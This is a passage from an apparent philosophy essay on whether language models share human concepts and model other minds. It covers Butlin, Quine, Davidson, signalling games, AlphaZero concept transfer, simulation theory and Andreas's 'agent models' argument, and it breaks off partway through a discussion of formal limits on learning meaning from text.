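3. A medical chatbot's function is to work out what is wrong with a patient and recommend what to do, and for this it needs information about the patient's skin.
4. GPT-3's function is to continue a text in a probable way, and for this it needs only information about words.
5. Therefore, the chatbot can represent rashes, while GPT-3 can represent only the word "rash".

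Representing rashes isn't quite enough for having the concept of a rash. Butlin adds that the chatbot must also satisfy the Generality Constraint. He thinks it probably would, because it has to deal with a swollen ankle as well as a swollen abdomen, and form hypotheses such as shingles before the patient mentions them.

GPT-3 answered 64.3% of the questions correctly on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, without being shown any examples, so it seemed to know about more than words. Butlin replies to this objection that a system can name the king who preceded John by representing only that sentences like "John succeeded Richard I" are common. This is close to Floridi and colleagues' point about Paris. Butlin also denies that people gave GPT-3 a new function by using it to answer questions. A chair doesn't acquire the function of a doorstop when someone props a door open with it, because that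 use didn't influence how the chair was made.

Another objection is that a chatbot can't share our concept of a headache because it has never had one. Its conception of headaches would combine excellent textbook knowledge with no experience. Butlin answers that this is a difference in conception, and that even large differences of this kind are compatible with shared content. Helen Keller, for example, was deaf and blind from infancy, and it is far from clear that she failed to understand the word "red".

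The fourth step is the weakest. A network might predict case histories better by tracking the patient's condition, just as it might predict stories better by tracking what the characters believe. Training would then have given some of its states the function of carrying information about patients. Butlin acknowledges that inferences from function to content are uncertain. He prefers the explanation in terms of common sentences partly because we would expect GPT-3 to repeat common misconceptions. But a person brought up on unreliable books would also repeat misconceptions, and she would still have beliefs about the world.

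Even if the argument works against GPT-3, it doesn't carry over to most current models. Butlin defines the relevant kind of function as the performance that a system's makers intended and that guided how they built or modified it. Developers now train models on tasks after pretraining, intending them to give good advice and write working programs. By this definition, a model trained to answer patients' questions has a medical function, even if it began as a text predictor.

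However, training can reward something other than what developers intend. If a rater has never seen the patient's skin, she may prefer a plausible diagnosis to a correct one, and the training will favour plausibility. When a developer runs a program that a model has written, the result depends much less on anyone's opinion. Butlin's theory may therefore apply differently to different concepts in the same model, with a better case for "file" than for "rash". Training on ratings also directly rewards a model for anticipating what people will approve of, so on this theory some of the model's states could have the function of carrying information about approval. Approval is a mental state, but a model could anticipate it without having any general notion of what people believe or want.

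### Interpretation without a shared language

W. V. O. Quine doubted that there is always a fact about whether two people mean the same thing. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or "stage in the life of a rabbit", since whenever one of these is present, so are the others. The linguist could ask further questions, but she would have to translate those too, and she could adjust their translations to fit any of the three meanings. Quine concluded that incompatible translations can fit all the possible evidence, and that nothing further makes one of them correct.

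If Quine is right, it is hard to see how successful communication could depend on sharing exactly the same content. The linguist and the speaker could hunt rabbits together for years even if there were no fact about whether "gavagai" means "rabbit". Quine thought the problem also arises within a single language.

Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, draw a different lesson from the example. They argue that because word use doesn't fix what a speaker means, people should judge mutual understanding by whether the speakers share a conceptual structure. They want researchers to align AI systems' concepts with human ones before trying to align the systems' values. One of their examples is an image classifier that had learned to label pictures "wolf" if they had snow in the background.

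A picture of a wolf on grass would show whether the classifier was responding to wolves or to snow. Quine's problem can't be settled this way, because no picture could distinguish rabbits from undetached rabbit parts. Looking inside the system wouldn't solve it either, because a researcher who found an internal state that was active whenever a rabbit was present would still have to decide what it stood for. But the mismatches that cause accidents are mostly like the wolf case, and suitable tests can find them.

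Donald Davidson developed Quine's approach into a general account of how people interpret one another. On this account, an interpreter must work out what a speaker believes and what her words mean at the same time, which is possible only by assuming that she is mostly right about obvious things. In *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs* (1986), he considered speakers like Sheridan's Mrs Malaprop, who says the title phrase when she means "a nice arrangement of epithets". Her listeners understand her even though nobody has used the words that way before. Davidson concluded that a speaker and a listener don't need to share a language beforehand, as long as they converge on an interpretation of what the speaker is saying now.

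Mrs Malaprop's listeners understand her because they arrive at the thought she meant to express, as the weak reading requires. Her case is sometimes taken as an example of communication without shared meaning, but it counts only against the view that people must share a fixed set of meanings in advance.

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), Davidson also argued against the idea that some creatures might think in concepts entirely unlike ours. We have evidence that a creature has thoughts only if we can interpret much of its behaviour as expressing beliefs, and interpreting it that way means finding a lot of common ground. Where the differences are smaller, he thought, there is no sharp line between a different concept and a different opinion.

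Other accounts do without shared content. Kabbach (2024), in *Language against Communication*, argues that mutual understanding is an assumption of theories of language rather than a discovery, and proposes a theory of communication as coordination that assumes neither shared meaning nor an objective standard of success. This fits the fact that we never compare our thoughts directly. But Loar's two television viewers could end their conversation satisfied, and a theory with no objective standard of success would have difficulty explaining what had gone wrong.

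### Where blue ends

To see how these views differ, imagine 100 colour chips numbered from the bluest to the greenest. The sender calls chips 1 to 50 blue and the rest green. The receiver also calls chips 51 to 55 blue, so they agree on 95 chips.

The sender picks a chip at random, hides it from the receiver and names its colour. If she says "blue", the chip is one of the first 50. The receiver expects one of the first 55, so he is never wrong. If she says "green", the chip is one of the last 50, but he expects one of the last 45. He is wrong when it is one of chips 51 to 55, which is one in ten of the chips she calls green. Overall, his expectation is right 95% of the time.

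| View | Do they share the concept "green"? | What happens with chip 53? |
|---|---|---|
| Communication needs the same content, and the content is an exact set of chips | No | Communication fails, as it does for every other chip |
| Social externalism | Yes, if they defer to the same community | At least one of them is mistaken about the chip, if the community's use settles its colour |
| Quine | There may be no fact about this | They differ in meaning or in opinion, and either description fits |
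| Davidson | Largely | The receiver can learn that this speaker's "green" starts at 51 |
| Similar content is enough | Not exactly | A minor failure in a mostly successful practice |
| Coordination is enough | It doesn't matter | A failure only if something depends on the chip |

The first view implies that the sender fails to communicate when she says that chip 90 is green, which is hard to believe. Someone who thinks communication requires shared content would do better to adopt social externalism, on which the two people share a concept but have slightly different conceptions of it. But this works less well for colours than for arthritis. There are no experts on where blue ends, and if English speakers disagree about chip 53, deferring to them won't settle the matter. So the view that similar content is enough seems more accurate. Words for mental states may be closer to "green" than to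 "arthritis", since people disagree about when a strong suspicion becomes a belief and don't usually consult anyone about it.

### Signalling games

David Lewis gave a general account of cases like this in *Convention* (1969). In a signalling game, a sender can see which of several states the world is in, but a receiver can't. The sender chooses a signal, the receiver sees it and chooses an act, and both benefit if the act suits the state. In Lewis's example, the sexton of a Boston church hangs one lantern if the British are coming by land and two if they are coming by sea, and Paul Revere gives the appropriate warning.

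The smallest interesting game has two states, two signals and two acts. The sender needs a rule for which signal to send in each state, and the receiver needs a rule for which act to perform after each signal. Each player has four possible rules, so there are sixteen combinations. If the states are equally likely, two of the combinations succeed every time, two always fail, and the other twelve succeed half the time. Lewis called the two perfect combinations signalling systems. In one, a single lantern means the British are coming by land, and in the other it means they are coming by sea. Neither system is better, and a lantern has no meaning until the players settle on one.

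The colour chips make a game with 100 states and two signals. Suppose the sender seals each chip in an envelope and says "blue" or "green", and the receiver puts the envelope in the drawer with that name. The two disagree about five of the chips, but whether this matters depends on who the chips are for. If they are for customers who draw the boundary where the sender does, all 100 end up in the right drawer, whatever the receiver would call blue. If the receiver wants the chips for himself, five are in the wrong drawer.

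Signalling games show that some useful communication doesn't require shared concepts. A rider who had no idea who the British were could still carry one message when he saw one lantern and a different message when he saw two. Something still has to connect the signal to the state of the world, but the practice as a whole can do this even if the two players have no matching thoughts.

It is less clear how much of human language works this way. A lantern signal can't be recombined with others to say that the British were expected by sea but came by land. Lewis's players also shared a great deal of understanding, since he explained conventions by what people expect of each other and know about each other's expectations. *Conceptual Alignment* (Stolk, Verhagen and Toni, 2016) notes that artificial agents can come to share new symbols by trial and error, but need thousands of interactions if they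 start with no common knowledge. People often manage it on the first attempt.

### Pairs who invent their own signals

Stolk, Verhagen and Toni think people communicate quickly because they work on shared concepts, not on signals. Part of their evidence comes from a game played without ordinary language. Two players sit at separate screens showing a three-by-three grid, and each controls a shape, such as a triangle or a circle. Only one player, the communicator, sees where both shapes should end up and which way they should point. She can plan for as long as she likes, but then has five seconds to move her shape around the grid while her partner watches. He then moves his shape to where he thinks it should go, and both players see whether they succeeded.

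The players have no agreed code, so they have to invent one. A communicator might move to her partner's target square, pause there, and then wiggle her shape to show which way his triangle should point. For some pairs, the number of wiggles gives the number of clockwise turns. In other pairs, the communicator instead leaves the square in the direction the triangle should point. The same movement can mean different things to different pairs, and even to the same pair on different trials. When her partner makes a mistake, the communicator changes her next signal according to what he got wrong, so she seems to be taking his interpretation into account.

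*Integrating stereotypes and factual evidence in interpersonal communication* describes a later version that made pointing especially difficult. Ninety-five seventeen-year-olds each played 40 trials with a partner who was working with the experimenters. The teenagers had to show where an object was hidden among 13 possible places, but could move only to the centres of nine squares, some of which contained more than one possible place. In *Instantaneous Conventions*, Misyak, Noguchi and Chater (2016) used even simpler signals in a different game and found that the same signal conveyed contradictory messages from one trial to the next, depending on what both players could see about the task.

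These results count against the idea that communication consists in decoding signals whose meanings both parties already know, but they don't show communication without shared concepts. Before the game began, both players understood squares, turns and goals, and they knew that one of them was trying to help the other. They lacked only a convention linking movements to those things. *Creating a communication system from scratch* describes a clear case in which two people had to convey words to each other by gesture alone. For "predator", one clawed at the air in the first game, and the other mimed a hulking figure and then someone running away in the second. By the ninth game both raised their arms and walked like a hulk, so they now shared a sign for a concept they had both had from the start.

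Stolk and colleagues also cite brain recordings as evidence that the players build something shared. In one experiment, activity in two regions involved in conceptual knowledge rose in both players before there was any signal to produce or interpret. *Cerebral coherence between communicators marks the emergence of meaning* describes another experiment, in which they scanned both partners at once. Activity in part of the right temporal lobe rose and fell together in real partners, but not in people from different pairs who had done the same task. The effect appeared when partners were working out new signals but not when they were using established ones.

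The synchrony may not show that partners share concepts, because they also share a run of successes and setbacks, which might lead them to think harder at the same moments without thinking the same thing. *Expectation violations signal goals in novel human communication* offers a simpler explanation of how people play these games, in which a sender can mark the important square by moving in a way the receiver wouldn't expect. The two players would then need similar expectations about how things move, but perhaps not a detailed picture of each other's thoughts.

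### Concepts with no human equivalent

The players in these games are all human and have a lot in common. Cappelen and Dever consider what would happen if one party were an AI system with concepts that people lack. Suppose average lifespans in a town are falling and nobody knows why. Researchers give a system medical records, weather data, crime reports and traffic records, and it identifies a crucial factor. The factor is present in some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. It might turn out to be a known parasite, but it might also be a cause that fits none of our categories, in which case no word of ours would translate the system's label.

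Davidson's argument suggests that a system's concepts can't be largely uninterpretable to us, because we could have no reason to credit it with concepts that we couldn't interpret. Cappelen and Dever give two replies. First, we might be able to tell that a system was sorting things intelligently even if none of our categories matched its groupings. Second, Davidson's method requires a speaker with beliefs and desires, which an AI system might lack even if its outputs had content. The first reply seems right about individual concepts, but it does less to undermine Davidson's main claim, since we recognise the sorting as intelligent only because we understand what the system is sorting and for what purpose. The second reply needs some other account of what gives the outputs their content, and Cappelen and Dever admit that not just any account will do. For example, we should reject an account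 on which the positions of a pet rock's quartz crystals mean that it's snowing.

They describe two ways to communicate with such a system. One, which they call bridging, is to find a human concept that is close enough to what the system represents, or that captures part of it. The other is to use a systematic correspondence, which may exist even when none of our concepts is close. For example, "ouch" expresses pain without describing anything, but someone who treated it as meaning "I am in pain" would understand most of what people do with it.

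The other way is to acquire the concept. We could introduce a word, "gloobish", for whatever the system has found. If the word just means "the feature the system picks out when its red light flashes", we have little more than a label. If it refers to the feature itself, as Putnam's "elm" referred to elms, we can start to think and learn about it directly. Cappelen and Dever aren't sure that people can defer to a machine in the way this requires, because deference may involve respecting someone's knowledge, and the machine may not know anything.

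The possibility that AI systems lack human concepts matters for AI safety because people give instructions in those concepts. Cappelen and Dever use Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being as an example. A system with no concept of injury couldn't follow the rule as stated, so its developers would have to find out whether it had some other concept suitably related to human welfare.

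### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Chess provides a real case of people trying to learn a machine's concepts. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became far stronger than any human. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could still recover many familiar human concepts from its network. This suggests that systems with different histories can arrive at some of the same concepts when they face the same problem, though the overlap may be only partial. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in a different chess network that plays at grandmaster level, human concepts could be detected with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers but only 50–65% in the deeper ones.

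Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people didn't. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that a direction in the network's internal activity can represent. To find one, they compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred in a position with lines it considered and rejected. They then searched for a direction that used as few of the network's units as possible and along which activity was consistently higher, or consistently lower, in the preferred line than in the rejected ones.

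The team tested each direction they found by choosing positions that exemplified it and using them to train an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in such positions. They kept a concept only if the training helped with new examples, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They also dropped 27.1% of the remainder because the network's activity on human games could account for them as well as its activity on AlphaZero's own games could. This is a reasonable but indirect test of novelty, since it uses AlphaZero's representation of human games rather than a measurement of what chess players think.

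Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took part in a three-stage experiment. They first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the concepts. Next, they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The team counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Nobody told the grandmasters what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

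| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| **Total** | **13 of 52 (25%)** | **24 of 51 (47%)** |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved his bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, so that Black would chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move left Black's king slightly exposed, which later made it worthwhile for White to give up the queen. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing the queen are both familiar ideas in chess, but the grandmasters found some of these combinations "not natural". The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

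Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. With four players and about a dozen puzzles each, this is only an encouraging pilot study. Its biggest weakness is that no grandmaster studied unrelated AlphaZero positions for comparison. Schut and colleagues did make that comparison with the earlier version of AlphaZero, which learned much less from randomly chosen positions than from examples of a concept. The grandmasters may have learned particular concepts, or just that the strange-looking move was often right in this experiment. Schut and colleagues accept that this might explain part of the improvement, though they think players at this level are already used to looking for such moves.

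If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, this is a case of creating shared concepts rather than communicating without them. The grandmasters would also have acquired the concepts in Cappelen and Dever's sense, because they could apply what they had learned to new positions without asking AlphaZero. Their concepts may still differ from AlphaZero's. Schut and colleagues say it isn't clear exactly what the examples of a single concept have in common, and two players could choose the same move for different reasons. The teaching also relied on the board, the rules and the aim of winning, which the grandmasters and AlphaZero already shared. The researchers in the town with falling lifespans would have much less to work with, since they couldn't check their grasp of the new factor as chess players can by playing out a position.

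## What it is to model another mind

A chess player can predict her opponent's next move in several ways. She can recall what people usually play in the position. She can imagine playing his side and see what she would do. Or she can reason that he wants to win her pawn, hasn't noticed that her bishop guards it, and will therefore take it. Each method may give her the right move, but the first doesn't consider what he thinks or wants. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about which methods people mostly use, and the same question arises about a language model that predicts what someone will say or do.

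Premack and Woodruff tested whether their chimpanzee, Sarah, solved an actor's problems by choosing what she would do herself. If she did, her choices shouldn't depend on who the actor was. So they filmed the same problems with Keith, her favourite trainer, and with a man they called Bill, for whom she had shown no affection. On each trial she chose between a photograph of a solution and one of a failure, such as the actor falling over a box. Sarah chose the solution on all eight of Keith's trials but on only two of Bill's eight. This counts against the idea that she was just putting herself in the actor's place. But she may have been choosing what she wanted to happen to each man, which wouldn't require any idea of what either man believed.

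Another test came closer to addressing belief and knowledge. Premack and Woodruff had Sarah watch an adult and a four-year-old attempt six tasks, to see whether she would expect the child to do worse. She chose the photograph of success five times out of six for each. The result was uninformative because, as Premack and Woodruff recalled afterwards, children of about that age can do all six tasks.

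### Theory-theory and simulation theory

According to theory-theory, people predict one another by using general knowledge of how mental states relate to perception, action and each other. Most of this knowledge is tacit, like a speaker's knowledge of grammar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives a central example. If someone wants an outcome and believes that an action will bring it about, then, other things being equal, she will decide to do it. On this view, modeling a mind means having such knowledge and applying it to a particular person.

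Theory-theorists disagree about where the knowledge comes from. According to *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (Ravenscroft 1997), the psychologist Alison Gopnik thinks children build it as scientists build theories, by revising their ideas when the evidence goes against them. Others think much of it is innate, partly because most children seem to arrive at the same theory at about the same age. A language model has no innate knowledge of people, so it would have to learn any such theory from its training. The philosopher David Lewis thought the everyday theory of the mind consists of platitudes that ordinary people would endorse, and people often write such platitudes down, so a model would have plenty of material to learn from.

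Simulation theorists think people need much less of this knowledge, because they can use their own minds as models. The chess player pretends to have her opponent's beliefs and aims, decides what she would do given them, and attributes that decision to him. An engineer can likewise find out how an aeroplane behaves in a storm by testing a scale model, without deriving the answer from aerodynamics.

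Simulation theory predicts that people will sometimes credit others with knowledge that only they themselves have, because simulating someone who knows less requires keeping one's own knowledge out of the simulation. GPT-4.1 made an error of this form in the Baltimore study when it overestimated how many residents knew about Homeland. It may have treated its own information about the neighbourhood as theirs, or it may just have learned that few people choose "don't know" in surveys. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way of prompting models that guards against such errors. The model first picks out the events in a story that a character knows about, then answers from those alone. If models did the first step perfectly, they would nearly solve some of the standard story tests.

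Dennett objected that simulating a mind is really a way of using a theory about it. If he imagines being a suspension bridge and asks what he will do when the wind blows, his answer depends on what he knows about bridges. He saw no reason why imagining someone else's beliefs should be different. Jane Heal and Alvin Goldman, two defenders of simulation theory, replied that people resemble one another far more than they resemble bridges, so someone who simulates a person can run a similar process in herself, and it will give the right result whether or not she knows why.

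This reply makes simulation depend on similarity, which is a problem for applying the theory to language models. A network may predict what a tired nurse will write, but nothing in it gets tired. Some simulation theorists also define simulation as the reuse of a mechanism that mainly does something else, such as making one's own decisions. A network trained only to predict text does nothing else, so it has no such mechanism to reuse. Its predictions about the nurse would have to rest on learned information, as theory-theory holds, even if psychologists would not recognise the form of that information. A model later trained to act as an assistant is a harder case, because it may use the same mechanism to choose its own next step and to predict a person's.

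Many philosophers now think people use both methods. Heal, for example, holds that we simulate other people's reasoning but need a theory for anything that isn't reasoning. If a friend wants sushi and believes she can order it from a certain restaurant, we can predict whom she will call just by imagining her situation. If she has taken an unfamiliar drug, we also need to know what the drug does to people.

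### The intentional stance

Both theories are about how a predictor works, while Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, starts from what the predictor is trying to get right. He distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. A physicist can use its physical make-up and the laws of physics. Someone who knows what an alarm clock is for can assume that it works as designed and predict when it will ring, without knowing whether it contains springs or a battery. Someone can also treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act to get what it wants. Dennett calls this third way the intentional stance, which he introduced in *Intentional Systems* (1971).

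He claims that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively in this way really has beliefs. A lectern doesn't qualify. We could predict that it will stay put by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but we already knew it wouldn't move. With people, the method tells us things we couldn't practically find out otherwise. Suppose Mrs Gardner answers the phone and says, "You're coming home early?", asks whether the caller is bringing the boss to dinner, and tells him to pick up some wine. A listener can predict that a car will arrive within the hour carrying two people and a bottle.

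If Dennett is right, there is no further fact about hidden inner beliefs that a model of someone's mind might miss. But predicting people accurately is still not enough to model their minds, as one of his examples shows. He imagines Martians who can calculate the path of every particle on Wall Street. They predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords will move as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. If that is all they do, they miss that he could have placed the order with quite different movements and the market would have responded the same way. Their predictions are perfect, but they haven't noticed the pattern that beliefs and desires consist in. So even on this undemanding view, a language model must predict people by using that pattern to count as modelling their minds.

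Dennett also thought that if we can predict a system's behaviour in a wide enough range of situations, this limits what could be inside it. A simple thermostat has a state that we might call a belief that the room is cold, but the same device could control the water level in a tank. If it could also see people shivering, infer the temperature from the date and buy its own fuel, it would need a far more complicated interior and would be hard to use for anything else. By the same reasoning, a language model that predicts people well in many kinds of situation must have a complex internal structure, but we can't tell from this whether it represents anyone's beliefs.

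### Behavioural predictors and causal models

Ravenscroft gives an example in which two different processes lead to the same prediction. John predicts that Betty will stop at a red traffic light. He may have reasoned that she believes stopping is safest, that she wants to be safe, and that people tend to do what they think will get them what they want. Or he may just know that most drivers stop at red lights. The philosopher Daniel Hutto suspects that people usually predict in the second way. If he is right, a language model that relied on such generalisations would be like us in this respect.

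A behavioural predictor forecasts what people will do, whether or not it represents their mental states. A causal model of a mind represents how beliefs and desires jointly produce action, so it implies what would change if one of them changed. If Betty comes to believe that the traffic light is stuck, John can still predict what she will do by reasoning about her beliefs, but knowing how most drivers behave won't help him.

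The difference is easier to see with numbers. Suppose Ann wants either tea or coffee, and an observer thinks each is equally likely. She believes that the tea is in the left cupboard and the coffee is in the right. She is a little absent-minded, so she opens the left cupboard with probability 0.9 if she wants tea and 0.2 if she wants coffee. The observer sees her open the left one. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that she wants tea by taking the chance that she wants tea and opens the left cupboard, and dividing it by the chance that she opens the left cupboard at all:

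P(tea | left) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82

The doorbell rings before Ann has taken anything out. While she is away, her flatmate moves the tea to the right cupboard, and he tells her so when she comes back. What she wants is the same as before, but one of her beliefs has changed. If she wants tea, she will now open the right cupboard with probability 0.9, assuming that she is as likely as before to go where she thinks the tea is. If she wants coffee, the probability is still 0.8. Weighting these by how likely she is to want each drink gives:

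P(right) = 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.8 ≈ 0.88

A table of how often Ann has opened each cupboard would still give 45%, because it doesn't include what her flatmate said. If he moves the tea and doesn't tell her, the causal model gives only 23%. A third method, which leaves out her beliefs and predicts her choice from where things really are, gives 88% whether he tells her or not.

| While Ann is away | Causal model | Past frequencies | Where things really are |
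|---|---|---|---|
| The tea stays on the left | 23% | 45% | 23% |
| The tea moves and she hears about it | 88% | 45% | 88% |
| The tea moves and she doesn't hear | 23% | 45% | 88% |

*Probability that Ann opens the right cupboard when she returns*

Only the last row distinguishes the causal model from the method that ignores Ann's beliefs, which is why psychologists use false-belief tasks. A more detailed table could also produce the numbers in the first column, if someone had watched her on enough mornings of each kind. Unlike the table, the causal model also gives an answer for mornings nobody has watched.

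Computer scientists call this reasoning inverse planning, because it takes a model of how people's minds lead to their actions and runs it in reverse, from the action to the mind. It gets harder when the observer knows neither what the person wants nor what she believes. Suppose he sees Ann open the right cupboard but doesn't know whether she has heard about the tea. She may want coffee, or she may want tea and have heard. If he began with even odds on both questions, the probability that she wants coffee rises to 62% and the probability that she has heard rises to 65%. He would need to see more of what she does to tell which explanation is right.

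The example fits both theory-theory and simulation theory, since the observer might get the figure of 0.9 from a general belief about absent-minded people or by imagining himself in Ann's kitchen.

### Whether the modeller must share the other person's concepts

The observer and Ann both have the concepts of tea, coffee and a cupboard. If he had to simulate her, he would need these concepts, because he can't pretend to believe that the tea has moved unless he can think about tea.

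A person can model another mind without sharing its beliefs. In the eighteenth century, many chemists thought that burning materials released a substance called phlogiston. A historian who knows that phlogiston doesn't exist can still predict that one of these chemists would expect a candle in a sealed jar to go out once the air could absorb no more of it. That knowledge makes her conception of phlogiston very different from his, but she has the concept in the sense that she can follow the inferences he would make about it.

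A student could make some of these predictions with only a list of rules, such as "P leaves things when they burn" and "air can hold only so much P". She could predict what the chemist will say about the candle without knowing that P is supposed to be a substance. But she won't be able to predict what he will say when he weighs some metal before and after heating it, unless the list covers that too. If she had enough rules and could combine them in new cases, she would have the concept by the standard of conceptual-role semantics. So the wider the range of someone's behaviour a modeller wants to predict, the more of his concept she needs.

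Simulation theorists disagree about whether the modeller needs the concepts of belief and desire. Goldman thinks she does, because after simulating someone's state, she must recognise it as, say, a belief and judge that the other person has it. Robert Gordon thinks that in most cases she doesn't. On his account, if she imagines being someone else, say Mr Tees, and sees the world from his perspective, she is already representing his state of mind. To find out whether he believes that it is raining, she only has to ask, within the pretence, whether it is raining.

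If Gordon is right, a language model could represent what the characters in a story believe without having much of a concept of belief. It might write dialogue that fits what each character has seen, but answer wrongly when asked whether a false belief can count as knowledge. Tests of the first ability would then provide little evidence about the second.

### From predicting text to modelling writers

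Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that training on text can produce partial models of the people who wrote it. He thinks of writing as a process with three stages. A writer has certain beliefs and desires, which lead her to form an intention to communicate something, which leads her to produce some words. The network sees only the words. The argument then runs:

1. What people believe and want affects what they write.
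2. The earlier part of a text therefore carries information about its writer's beliefs and desires, and these affect what comes next.
3. A network that infers them and uses them can predict the rest of the text better than one that doesn't.
4. Training favours whatever improves prediction.
5. Training will therefore tend to produce networks that infer writers' beliefs and desires.

His example of the second step is a text that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Few people believe that root vegetables are sentient, so general knowledge of the world is little help in predicting what comes next. A good prediction depends on what else a person with that belief would probably think.

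The reasoning is the same as with Ann, except that words replace cupboards. For an ideal predictor:

P(next words | text so far) = Σ P(writer's state | text so far) × P(next words | writer's state, text so far)

The sum runs over every state of mind the writer might be in. The first factor is the probability of each state given what she has already written, like the observer's 82% for Ann's desire. The second is the probability of what she writes next if she is in that state.

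Andreas tested a very simple version of the idea. He imagined an encyclopedia with three types of author. Some believe the statements on list A, some believe those on list B, and some believe everything on both lists, including contradictions. Each article contains ten statements by one author. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles without author labels. When the network generated articles, 31% were consistent with an A author, 33% with a B author, and 36% only with an author who believed everything. The network had learned that individual articles were often coherent even though the encyclopedia as a whole was not.

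Andreas could also read the type of author from the network's internal activity after the fifth token, with 98% accuracy. If each token is one statement and the lists don't overlap, 98% is about the highest accuracy possible, because in about one article in 48, an author who believes everything draws all five statements from the same list by chance. When he set the activity to its average value for A authors, 89% of the statements the network produced came from list A.

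This shows that a network can learn to infer something unlabelled about writers and use it. But the authors in this world have no desires and take no actions, and their "beliefs" are just lists. To track these beliefs, the network only needs to register which lists the statements so far have come from, which is closer to recognising the genre of a text than to understanding why someone wrote it.

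Andreas also discusses a 2022 experiment by Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans, in which a model answered questions whose most common answer on the internet is false. With an ordinary prompt, about 38% of its answers were true. This rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a Professor Smith who had thought carefully, and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. None of the prompts included information about the questions. The model may have inferred what each writer was trying to do, or it may have learned that text mentioning professors tends to continue differently from text about conspiracies. We can't tell which from this experiment. Andreas claims only that models sometimes infer partial and approximate versions of a writer's beliefs, desires and intentions.

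Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, makes the stronger claim that predicting text, as language models are trained to do, is harder than being one of the people who wrote it. Anyone can make up a nonsense word, but predicting which one a particular person will make up requires knowing a great deal about that person. An actress who plays a friend convincingly must know which mistakes the friend would make, but she doesn't have to be prone to them herself. Yudkowsky also concludes that it would be surprising if a network that learned to predict text thought as people do.

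If this is right, it supports the idea that networks model writers but weakens the idea that they do so by resembling those writers. Yudkowsky was arguing against describing language models as "simulators". That term comes from the pseudonymous writer janus, as a reply to Yudkowsky's essay notes, and has little to do with simulation theory. For janus, a simulator is a model trained on prediction that can generate a whole sequence, such as a conversation or a series of chess positions, by repeatedly sampling its own next step.

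Several commenters objected to Yudkowsky's comparison between the two tasks. Another commenter defended the essay against one of them, but agreed that the best possible score on a task tells us little about the score a particular system will reach. One of Yudkowsky's own examples illustrates this. The internet probably contains a list of large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. A perfect predictor of that list would have to factor the numbers, so training on it rewards factoring, but Yudkowsky says GPT obviously won't learn to do this when the primes are large.

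### Reasons to doubt the argument

One objection is that a network may not need to infer anything about the writer. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) makes this point formally, calling a summary of the preceding text sufficient for prediction if the correct probabilities for the next token depend only on that summary. Given such a summary, no other information about the text can improve the network's predictions. In the simplest case, the next token depends only on the current one, and the network needs no information about earlier tokens. If a woman who believes her boss is honest and a woman who merely wants him to think so would continue a letter in the same way, distinguishing between them at that point would not lower the network's training loss.

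The equation for the ideal predictor is true of the correct probabilities however a network arrives at them, so it doesn't help here. A network could calculate the left side correctly without representing anything on the right side, just as a sufficiently detailed table could give the correct answers about Ann.

Shortcuts have to grow as the situations become more varied, though. Suppose Ann might want any of ten things, and might believe that each is in any of ten cupboards. A table with an entry for every combination of a desire and a set of beliefs would need 100 billion entries. A single rule, that she goes where she thinks the thing she wants is, covers them all. A smaller table could leave out her beliefs about things she doesn't want, but whoever made it would have to know that those beliefs don't matter, which is part of what the causal model represents. Large bodies of text describe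 many different people and situations, so a causal model might well be more compact than a set of shortcuts. It isn't clear that training finds the most compact solution, or that it finds the same one for every kind of mental state.

A different objection is that text leaves out too much. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, prove a limit on how well any system can recover what a speaker meant from her words alone. They take an example from Wittgenstein in which a builder shouts "Slab!" and his workmate brings him one. Suppose that on another day the same shout would be a warning, and that the two meanings are equally common. Then nobody who has only the word can be right more than half the time, no matter how much text they have studied. In general, they split the uncertainty that remains once we know the words into two parts:

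H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

Here M is the meaning, U is the utterance and C is the context. H measures uncertainty, and I measures how much the context reduces uncertainty about the meaning beyond what the words do. In the builder's case, the context removes all the uncertainty, so the first term on the right is zero and the whole limit comes from the second.

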